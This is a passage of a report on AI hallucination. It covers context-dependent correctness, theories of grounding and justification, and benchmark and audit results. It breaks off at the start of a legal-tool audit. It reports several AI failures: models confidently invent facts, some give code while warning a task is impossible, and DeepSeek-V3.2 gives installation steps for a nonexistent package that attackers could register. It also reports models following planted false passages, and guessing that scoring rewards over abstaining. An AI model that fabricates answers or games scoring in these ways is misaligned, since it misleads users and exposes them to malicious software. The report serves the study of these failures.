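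Adding a date makes the question "Who is the UK prime minister?" specific enough to have one true answer. "Andy Burnham was the UK prime minister on 1 November 2026" will still be true in 2030, and a contextualist would struggle to find a serious purpose for which it is false. However, a true sentence can be the wrong answer to a question. "Keir Starmer was prime minister on 1 December 2025" will also always be true, but it doesn't tell someone who asks in November 2026 who the prime minister is.

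### What does PGGB stand for?

Kalai and colleagues open their *Nature* article with this question, which they put to three chatbots on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT replied that the letters "can stand for different things depending on context" and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude suggested an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues count all three answers as wrong and add that a reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context.

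Geneticists already used the abbreviation PGGB for the PanGenome Graph Builder, a set of programs that combines many genomes into one graph so that researchers can compare them without treating any single genome as the standard. Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) present it in *Building pangenome graphs*. *A draft human pangenome reference* had used PGGB in 2023, and *Accessing crop genetic diversity via pangenomics* still used the same abbreviation in 2026.

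"PGGB" has another meaning for readers of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. h2g2's *Pan Galactic Gargle Blaster Recipes*, a page written by members of the public, uses it for a fictional cocktail with many real imitations. The question is therefore more like one about the word "bank" than one about the word "I", because PGGB has several fixed expansions and the asker's interests show which one is relevant. A cocktail recipe would not help a geneticist, nor would a bioinformatics manual help someone planning a themed party.

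The chatbots' answers are still wrong. Their three expansions match neither of these uses, and mentioning that the answer depends on context doesn't make an invented meaning common. But which replies are correct does depend on who is asking. "I don't know" is acceptable, "PanGenome Graph Builder" is correct for some askers, and a reply that gives both expansions and names the field for each would serve everyone in these two groups.

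### Correctness as a relation

These examples suggest that correctness is a relation between five things, which one could write as

Correct(a, q, c, t, σ),

where a is the answer, q is the question, c is the context in which someone asks it, t is the time that the question concerns, and σ is the standard of precision. Kaplan's contexts already include the time of asking. A separate t is useful because people also ask about other times, as in "Who was prime minister in 2025?"

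| Question | What varies | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK prime minister? | Time: November 2025 | Keir Starmer |
| Who is the UK prime minister? | Time: November 2026 | Andy Burnham |
| What does PGGB stand for? | Context: a genetics laboratory | PanGenome Graph Builder |
| What does PGGB stand for? | Context: a *Hitchhiker's Guide* fan club | Pan Galactic Gargle Blaster |
| Is France hexagonal? | Standard: a general's rough sketch | Yes |
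| Is France hexagonal? | Standard: a geographer's survey | No |

The function f in the diagonal proof of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli takes only a string and returns one correct output, so it can't represent any of these pairs if the string contains only the question. The obvious fix is to add the date, the asker's field and the required precision to the string. The proof still works because the longer input is also a string, so context-dependence doesn't refute the theorem. But anyone who applies the theorem to real conversations has to say what the strings contain, and if Travis is right, no one can list every relevant feature in advance.

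Kalai and colleagues' general theorem allows a prompt to have several valid responses. Both expansions of PGGB could then count as valid, but so would a cocktail recipe given to a geneticist, unless the prompt indicates who is asking. Their model of arbitrary facts allows only one correct answer per question, so it cannot accept both expansions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's language-generation game requires something like eternal sentences, because a string that belongs to the true language at one step belongs to it at every later step.

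Missing context also causes errors, even without diagonalisation or rare facts. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 people who ask about PGGB are geneticists and 20 are *Hitchhiker's Guide* fans, and that the system receives only the question. If it has to give one expansion, its best strategy is to always give the geneticists' one, which is wrong for 20 people. No amount of training can reduce that number, because both groups enter the same input. But the system can avoid the errors by asking which meaning the person intends or by giving both. A system with no access to the date can't reliably name the current prime minister, but it can name the last one it has a record of and give the date of the record.

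Once the question, context, time and standard are clear, an answer can be plainly true. Truth is therefore not a matter of opinion, and a system cannot excuse every mistake by appealing to context. Someone who insisted that Starmer was still prime minister on 1 November 2026 would be mistaken, even if they sincerely believed it and many old web pages supported the claim.

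## What ties an answer to its sources and to the world

Developers often call an answer "grounded" if documents support it. Philosophers use the same word for the connection between words and the things they are about. In this report, "source grounding" means the support that identified documents give to an answer, and "semantic grounding" means the connection between words and things.

Grounding in a source and reference to the world do not imply each other. A search function that copies a sentence from an encyclopedia gives an answer perfectly grounded in its source, but few people would think the function itself refers to anything. Someone who says from memory that the city of Paris has ten million inhabitants is referring to Paris, but has no source and is wrong.

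In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five senses of "grounding". A word can be connected to a thing in the world, to sensations and movements, to other words, to what another speaker means by it, or to a store of knowledge. Their example of the last is MYCIN, a 1970s program that looked up medical rules to diagnose blood infections. They argue that only the connection to things in the world can explain how words come to be about anything, because the other four connect representations to more representations.

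### Learning meaning from text

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, apart from the meaning people give them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. He thinks a person who already spoke another language might just manage it, as codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts. A person with no first language would only be led from one unfamiliar word to another, and Harnad thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is in that position.

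Harnad's proposed solution is to connect some words to the senses. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". He suggested neural networks as a way to learn visual categories. Language models are neural networks, but one trained only on text has no sights or sounds to sort into categories.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which depends on a link between that form and something outside language. In their example, a model trains on a vast number of Java programs but never sees what any of them does, and is then asked to run a new program and give the output. They agree that the test is unfair and say that this is their point, since the training data lack the information the task requires and more data of the same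 kind wouldn't supply it.

They also concede that real collections of Java code include tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, which a suitably equipped learner could use to learn some of the code's meaning. They exempt systems whose training data go beyond form, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to current assistants, which developers also train on human ratings and often on images or the results of running code.

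### The "not factual" theorem

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, EMNLP 2023) presents a similar theorem. It defines a model as "factual" if everything the model outputs is true, and states that a standard kind of neural language model is not factual. Models of this kind learn from a collection of texts which strings are probable, and answer a prompt with the most probable string.

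The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in which states of affairs are real. The training texts, the prompt, the learned probabilities and the meaning of every sentence are the same in both, so the model gives the same output, which is true in one world and false in the other. The training procedure provides no information about which world is the actual one, so the most probable answer can be false.

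A second theorem covers models trained only on true statements. Every sentence in the training texts is true in both worlds, but an output that goes beyond those texts is true in one and false in the other. For example, the correct opening hours of a thousand swimming pools don't determine the hours of the next one.

As Bouyamourn notes, this doesn't mean that language models always hallucinate. The argument also doesn't give an error rate. It varies the facts while holding the texts fixed, although in reality texts depend on facts. Bouyamourn's example of a probable falsehood is that Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election. If Trump had won, newspapers would have printed different reports, and a model trained on them would have learned different probabilities.

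The proof also treats each sentence as if it could be true or false regardless of the others. But if the training texts logically imply an answer, the answer can't be false while the texts are true. Where the texts don't settle the matter, the argument applies to anyone relying on evidence that falls short of proof, not just to neural networks. A historian, for example, could have the same documents even if the events had been different.

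### Reference without accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can refer to things in the world, and they set two conditions for this. The first is that something inside the model carries information about the thing, as smoke does about fire. Text provides an indirect link of this kind, because its authors have seen and handled the things they write about. Most people can likewise talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly traces any reference in language models to the patterns that people leave in text when they refer to things.

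The other condition is that the internal state must have the function of carrying this information, as the heart has the function of pumping blood. Hearts have that function because pumping blood helped animals with hearts to survive. Pretraining seems to select only for predicting words. But if human raters later prefer factually accurate answers, further training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this selection gives those states the required function.

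They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on records of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that encoded the board position. When the researchers altered one of these states so that a piece changed sides, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match.

A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière shows that whether a model's words refer to anything has little to do with whether they are correct. Suppose a model's random starting values happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model would not refer to anything, because it has no history of training. Yet it would produce the same text as the trained model, including the same mistakes. A model can also refer to things and still hallucinate, as they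 stress, because a claim has to be about Paris to be wrong about it.

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem of achieving it remains unsolved. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models circumvent this problem. People have connected their words to the world through perception, action and social life, and models draw on the resulting texts. On this view, a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that Paris is the capital. Giving it photographs or search results doesn't help, because these are also representations.

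Both sides accept that a text-trained model is connected to the world through human beings. They disagree about whether this indirect connection is enough for the model's words to refer to things. Floridi and colleagues compare the model to Poe's raven, which can repeat "Nevermore" without knowing what it means. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that the indirect connection explains how a model comes to refer, just as it explains how people can refer to uranium without having encountered it. In a later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they point to robots whose training rewards successful action, so that some of their internal states persist because they help change the world in a particular way. Floridi and colleagues don't count current robots as grounded either, because robots process sensor data and lack human experience.

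Floridi and colleagues also conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucinations, which they define as statements that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable human sources. If the sources list light, carbon dioxide and water as the inputs of photosynthesis, the answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, while an answer that adds "soil" is a hallucination. Like Imamura, they count a refusal as sound, so a lack of semantic grounding can't by itself make hallucination inevitable. A model whose words had no connection to the world could still avoid hallucinating by refusing every question.

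Their definition measures whether an answer is grounded in its sources, and they acknowledge that an answer can pass this test and still be untrue, because the sources may be wrong. They also class some correct answers as failures. For example, a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna correctly answered a question about Python programming, but the answer failed because the company's documents didn't support it.

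### Following one claim to its source

Suppose someone in Cambridge, England, asks a chatbot whether the local swimming pool is open on Mondays. The chatbot answers yes and cites a web page. The page establishes the answer only if five conditions all hold. Researchers have measured how often some of these conditions fail in search assistants and legal research tools, but the rates below are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

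| Link | Example of a failure | Rate of success | All links so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system finds a relevant source | The search returns only a history of the pool | 98% | 98.0% |
| The source was true when written | Someone typed the wrong hours | 97% | 95.1% |
| The source is still current | The pool has since changed its hours | 95% | 90.3% |
| The source concerns the same thing | The page is about a pool in Cambridge, Massachusetts | 96% | 86.7% |
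| The source entails the claim | The Monday hours apply only in term time, and it is August | 99% | 85.8% |

If the links fail independently, the chance that all five hold is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.858,

or about 86%. Although no single link fails more than 5% of the time, about one answer in seven lacks full support. If the system abstains whenever it finds no source, it answers 98% of the questions, and about 88% of those answers have full support. Some of the unsupported answers will still be true by luck, for instance because the pools in both Cambridges open on Mondays.

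The links may well not be independent. The five failure rates add up to 15%, so if no two failures ever hit the same answer, 85% of answers have full support. If every other failure hits an answer whose source is also out of date, the figure is 95%. Whatever the pattern, the overall figure has to lie between these two. (Multiplying the rates would be exact if each one counted only the cases in which all the earlier links had held.)

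But dependence can harm some users more than this narrow range suggests. Suppose one question in ten is about a little-known pool, and all the failures fall on those questions. The links' success rates for little-known pools are then 80%, 70%, 50%, 60% and 90%. If the links fail independently within that group, only about 15% of its answers have full support. The overall figure still rises to about 92%, because every answer about a well-known pool is fully supported.

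### Checking the checks

A careful user could check the web page by phoning the pool, but the receptionist might be reading from the same page. The user could then ask a lifeguard, but the lifeguard might be thinking of last year's timetable. If 3% of pages are wrong and each check catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, one check leaves 0.3% wrong and two leave 0.03%. The error rate never reaches zero, and the user would need further evidence that each check catches that many errors.

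Checking whether the page entails the claim raises a similar problem. A person or program has to judge what "Monday, term time only" implies about a Monday in August, and either can make mistakes. Writing down the rule of inference doesn't remove the need for judgement, because at some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion and asks for another premise connecting all three to it.

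Philosophers call this the regress of justification. Ancient sceptics argued that anyone who keeps asking for reasons will go on forever, go round in a circle or stop at something unsupported. Foundationalists reply that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. René Descartes looked for foundations that he could not doubt, such as his own existence, but those are not enough to establish everyday facts such as a pool's opening hours. Most modern foundationalists also accept ordinary perception, unless there is a reason to distrust it. Someone who walks through the pool's open door on a Monday can see that it is open without checking a web page. But people can misperceive things, and a chatbot that works from documents has to rely on what other people saw.

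Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, so agreement between sources helps justify an answer. Suppose two web pages each have an 86% chance of fully supporting the answer. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is about 2%, but if one copied from the other, their agreement adds almost no evidence. Coherence also doesn't ensure truth, since the events in a well-plotted novel fit together too.

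Fallibilists think that knowledge requires truth and a good justification, but that the justification doesn't have to rule out every possibility of error. This is compatible with either of the other views. Suppose you phoned the pool this morning, a competent receptionist told you it was open, and it is. A fallibilist would say that you know it is open, even though you could have had the same phone call on a day when a burst pipe closed the pool ten minutes later. On that day, you would not have known it was open, because nobody can know something false.

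A true belief backed by good evidence may still not be knowledge. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. His belief is true, but most philosophers deny that he knows the time. The same goes for a user who gets the right hours from the page about the wrong Cambridge. A high probability of being right may not be enough either. Many people would say that you can't know before the draw that your lottery ticket will lose, even if its chance of winning is one in a million. Yet they would say that you can learn the result from a newspaper that misprints numbers more often than that.

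David Lewis objected in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996) that it sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but hasn't ruled out every way of being wrong about it. Fallibilists can answer that requiring people to rule out every error is worse, because they would then know almost nothing about the world outside their own minds. If fallibilism is right, a chatbot's user can sometimes learn from a well-sourced answer, even though the developer can't guarantee that it is correct.

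### What perfect grounding would take

Bouyamourn outlines a system that would come close to perfect source grounding. It collects a set of verified sentences and adds their paraphrases. A language model then proposes an answer, and the system prints it if it belongs to the set and prints "I don't know" otherwise. Bouyamourn calls a system "faithful" if its answers always match its evidence, and "factual" if the evidence is also correct. For a system that learns about the world through sensors, the proof that it is factual assumes an "oracle", a component that is never wrong about what is true.

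The method would reduce coverage, as Bouyamourn acknowledges, because the system could output only what it can verify. Applied strictly, the method would even reject "The pool is open on Mondays" if the evidence were "The pool is open every day", because the two sentences are not paraphrases of each other.

A system can make most links in the chain very strong if it gives up some coverage or convenience. It can abstain when it finds no source. It can ask which Cambridge the user means and match the pool's full address. It can copy a sentence word for word instead of judging what the sentence implies. But grounding can't be perfect, because the system can't guarantee that the source is true when the user asks. The author finished the page before then, and the same page could exist whether or not a pipe burst this morning. Another document would have the same weakness, and a sensor at the pool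 could break.

Some claims don't have this problem. A correct proof doesn't go out of date, and a claim about the document itself doesn't depend on the state of the pool. A program can check the claim "On 2 November 2026, the pool's website gave its Monday hours as 7 a.m. to 9 p.m." against a saved copy of the page. That claim will still be true if a burst pipe closes the pool, so it doesn't guarantee that a swimmer will find the pool open.

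## Controlled experiments on dates, context, search and abstention

The swimming-pool example used invented success rates. Experimenters can measure real ones by establishing the correct answers in advance and changing one thing at a time, such as the text before a question, access to the web or the penalty for a wrong answer. The results apply to particular models on particular questions. A score means little without a date, because developers replace their models every few months.

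### Questions whose answers change

FreshQA, which Tu Vu and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of how models handle changing facts. Some of its 600 questions have answers that never change, others have answers that change slowly or quickly, and the rest contain a false premise that the model ought to point out. Someone has to keep the answer key up to date, or models with outdated knowledge can outscore models with current knowledge. If a key lists the holders of 100 public offices and ten of them have since left, a model that knows all the current holders will score 90%, while one whose training ended on the day the key was written could score 100%.

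Many test designers avoid this problem by leaving out changing facts. SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers should stay the same. Its makers estimate that about 3% of its answer key is wrong, so a perfect system would score about 97%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, so the test can barely distinguish a very good search assistant from a perfect one. It also doesn't measure whether an assistant would detect that a fact had changed, such as who is prime minister.

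Another way to keep an answer key from going out of date is to test models on an invented world. *HalluWorld* (May 2026) uses a reference world to define what is true, so outside events can't change the answers. On the 12 hardest combinations of level and text format, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%, and the newer GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1%. A combination qualified for this group only if at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more on it, so these figures don't estimate how often a model errs in general. GPT-5.5's rate also varied widely between combinations, and was 0% on two of them and 37.5% on another.

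### True and false context

The obvious remedy for a model's outdated knowledge is to put current information before the question. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested what happens when that information is right and when it is wrong. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two collections that come with supporting passages, and used GPT-4.1 mini to write versions of the passages that pointed to a plausible wrong answer. Three fairly small open models (Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the misleading one.

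The models answered many questions correctly nearly every time when given the correct passage, and got many wrong nearly every time when given the misleading one. Without a passage, the results fell in between. On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly until it was given a misleading passage, the passage tended to lower the model's uncertainty, as measured from the scores it gave to candidate words.

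In one demonstration, researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. It answered Joe Biden, which had been correct when it was trained. When they gave it the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered Oliver Trump. When they instead only told it to think about who had won, it answered that it didn't know.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues' prompt told the models to answer strictly from the sources provided. A model that repeated a false passage was following its instructions, and its answer was well grounded in its source. The experiment shows that these models follow a bad source when told to rely on it, but not how often they would contradict one without that instruction, or how larger models would behave.

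Models can also make the opposite mistake and override a source that is right. GDELT Project's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge Problems* says several leading models did this when given reports of the declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024. The models moved the events to a different country, often one that had been through a coup or martial law before, or replaced the head of state with one from an earlier coup or period of martial law. The observation is informal and gives no model names or error rates, so it shows only that the mistake can happen.

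A developer therefore cannot safely build in a rule that the model should always trust the page, which may be false, or always trust its memory, which may be out of date. A question about the current president may contain nothing to indicate whether the page is false or the memory is outdated.

### Steady answers and true answers

A user who can't check an answer might ask again and see whether it changes. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, turned this idea into a measurement. They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions that began with a harmless sentence on the same topic, then scored how little the mix of answers shifted. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they noted that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The main experiment covered 16 models and six benchmarks.

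Stable answers were more likely to be right. When a right answer and a wrong answer to SimpleQA questions were picked at random, the right one had the higher stability score about 82% of the time, averaged over the models. Asking the models how confident they were did no better than chance. The figure for stability scores reached 92% on simple arithmetic problems, but only 60% on high-school statistics.

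On many questions in the statistics test, the models were stable but wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models shared misconceptions about these questions, and warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong". They sorted the questions by whether accuracy and stability were above or below the median, so this grouping doesn't show how often a user would meet a stable error.

Asking a model the same question more than once can reveal that it is guessing, but not that it has learned something false. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and picks each of 365 dates with equal probability. Two independent answers will agree only once in 365 attempts on average, so asking twice nearly always exposes the guess. But if a misconception appears so often in the training text that the model repeats it 90% of the time, two independent answers will both contain it 81%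 of the time. Repetition can miss outdated facts for the same reason. A model trained in 2025, with no access to the date or the web, could name Keir Starmer as prime minister every time it was asked, even after he had left office.

### What remains after a web search

Search can supply facts that a model lacks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for three models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without search, Claude answered 30.6% of the factual questions correctly and Gemini answered 76.4%. On a separate test with search, they scored 73.2% and 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of search exactly. Still, the gap between these two models was about 46 percentage points without search and about 11 with it, as one would expect if search made up for facts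 that the weaker model had not memorised.

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard, a harder test, in February 2026. Its 950 opening questions cover law, medicine, research papers and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to support its factual claims with citations. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each field except programming and sampled up to five claims from each answer.

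An automated judge checks each claim by searching the web in up to five rounds, opening the most relevant pages and PDFs, and picking out the passages that bear on the claim. It then decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether the work supports what the model attributes to it. A claim that fails on either point counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper but says that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim fails on the second point because the paper requires answers that don't change.

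The table gives the overall hallucination rates for two models and, for research questions only, the two kinds of failure.

| Model | Overall rate | Reference failures, research | Content failures, research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

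Search removed most of the invented references, but many claims still went beyond what their sources supported. The swimming-pool example assumed a 1% failure rate for this last step from source to claim. HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, so its rates don't predict how often a model will get opening hours wrong, but they show that finding the right page can be easier than reporting accurately what it says. One reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which Fan and colleagues say the models could not open directly from the links they found. Search also didn't help everywhere. In programming, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 25.7% without search and 29.0% with it.

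A claim can fail this test and still be true, because the judge looks for support in a source. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them on 87.9% of the decisions about content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. If the judge errs at the same rate on the claims in the table as it did on this sample, and all its errors go in one direction, Opus 4.5's content failure rate with search could be as low as 17% or as high as 42%.

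Errors could spread as conversations grew longer, with between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappearing in its later answers. More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucinations. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8% with a little reasoning, but it rose to 33.5% at the medium setting before falling to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting.

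### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

A system that can't find or support an answer can still abstain, but ordinary scoring discourages this. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how much the scoring matters, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models. They compared each model's usual answers with its answers under a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and judged whether the answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

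They also tried what they call an open rubric, which means that the question itself states how the answer will be scored. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than nothing only if

p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of three and nine points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. Under a closed rubric, the model isn't told the penalty and has to guess it.

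Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then the result with it. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from two published scores, because a score with a one-point penalty is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers, rule not stated | Wrong answers, rule not stated | Score with a stated one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
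| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, but it would have made GPT-5 look worse on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. With the stated penalty, the check made all four models look better. It can't catch an error that the model makes twice, and about a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

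Most of the reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from telling the model about it. If the examiner applies the one-point penalty without announcing it, the check still raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty raises the score only slightly more, to 0.30. The announcement has a larger effect without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

Stating the rule also lets a cautious model get more answers right when guessing is harmless. With no rule stated, the cautious GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and the older o4-mini answered 20.6%. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty and the models should always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The extra guesses gave GPT-5-mini about six more right answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones, so it had evidently been right to abstain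 on most of those questions.

The four larger models abstained more often as the stated penalty increased, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Because SimpleQA questions have short answers, the experiment does not show how a model should abstain on one doubtful sentence in a long report.

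### The most accurate model and the most cautious one

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) also argues that accuracy-based tests probably contribute to factual errors. It introduced a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The company reports each model's accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partly correctly or abstained from. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions.

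In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the wrong answers as a share of that 21%, was about 57%.

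Someone who put 100 such questions to Fable 5.2 could therefore expect about 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and nine that were partial or missing. With either version of Gemini 4, they could expect four or five wrong answers at most, because the 4% applies only to questions the model doesn't get right. A researcher who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who acts on answers without checking them might prefer Gemini 4. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

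Both records improved during 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so accuracy has probably improved by more than the 22-point rise in the record. Leaked answers probably don't explain the scores, because net scores across 86 models were almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

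### Requests that nobody can fulfil

On some requests, every attempt at a full answer is wrong. For *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote 270 such programming requests. Some contradict a theorem, such as a request to count the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a software package that doesn't exist. The researchers added 91 similar requests that a programmer could fulfil, to catch models that refuse everything.

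The experiment covered 17 models with openly available weights, ranging from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. On the impossible requests, 54% of the responses were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest avoided hallucinating in another way, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the possible requests was a wrongful refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

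Larger models were much better at spotting some kinds of impossibility than others.

| Size of model | Requests that are impossible in theory | Requests that name something nonexistent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

The percentages are hallucination rates. Even the largest models had a rate of 85% for nonexistent packages in the programming languages JavaScript and Rust. When asked to use dotenv-vault-lite, an invented JavaScript package, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious software under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

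The wording of a request also affected the hallucination rate. It was 64% when the researchers presented a task as a routine piece of internal documentation, and about 44% when they presented it as a casual question or as something a learner wanted to know. In 19% of the hallucinations, the response included a warning that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, but still provided the code.

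MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, 23%, but it failed to answer 28 of the 361 requests because it used its entire text allowance on reasoning. The researchers repeated those 28 with an allowance eight times as large, and the model still failed to answer five. A user waiting for one of those five answers would have been in the same position as someone waiting for a proof-search program that may never stop.

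Dasu and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so the rates they found may be too high for those products. They also gave the models no way to check what they wrote. A coding assistant that looks up every package name in the official registry could catch most invented packages, whatever the size of its model. The lookup would not catch the error when the assistant credits a real package with a function it doesn't have.

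### Which errors the proofs predicted

The difference between theoretical impossibilities and invented packages resembles Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can work out from general principles that no program counts distinct items exactly in a fixed amount of memory, but not whether anyone has published a package called serde_ultra. Guo and Li's result on limited memory is an even closer match, because it predicts that a model which recognises nearly every real name will also accept some false ones. But it doesn't predict a rate of 85%, and the models' tendency to go along with routine-sounding requests must account for part of that.

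In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some little-known and some invented. The models gave more false answers about the little-known items and abstained more often on the invented ones. The researchers suggest that a little-known item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess but too few to make it correct. This fits the theorem on singletons, which concerns facts that the training data barely cover. It is harder to reconcile with the programming results, where most models treated invented packages as real. The two experiments differ in their models, subjects and wording, and neither isolates the cause.

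The theorem doesn't apply to models that have learned to abstain, so it is compatible with the falling hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis recorded. The results also agree with Kalai and colleagues' separate proof that guessing beats abstaining under ordinary scoring. The consistency check lowered all four models' scores when errors carried no penalty and no rule was stated.

Diagonalisation did not predict any of the measured rates. Turing's theorem even makes one kind of request easier to handle, because a model trained on text about the halting problem can identify a request for a program that solves it as impossible.

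The proofs also don't explain why a model misreports a paper that it has found and cited. The right answer is on the page, so the model doesn't have to guess a missing fact or settle an undecidable question. No theorem described so far sets a minimum for such errors on ordinary documents, and better models may keep reducing them. On HalluHard, without reasoning or search, the overall hallucination rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for its successor GPT-5.2.

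## Audits of products in use and the accuracy claimed for them

Controlled experiments test models under conditions that researchers choose. Customers use a finished product, which may combine a model with a search system, a private database, hidden instructions and filters. Companies sometimes advertise a level of accuracy for these products. Outsiders can audit a product by asking it questions and grading the answers, which lets them check the company's claim without knowing how the product works inside.

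### Hallucination-free legal citations

In 2023 advertising for AI legal research tools, Casetext claimed to eliminate hallucination, Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid it, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The companies credited retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a database and gives the model the documents it finds along with the user's question.

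Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running them, so they could not keep only the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty questions covered general law, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 covered law that varies from place to place or had recently changed. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion.

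The researchers graded each answer on two points:

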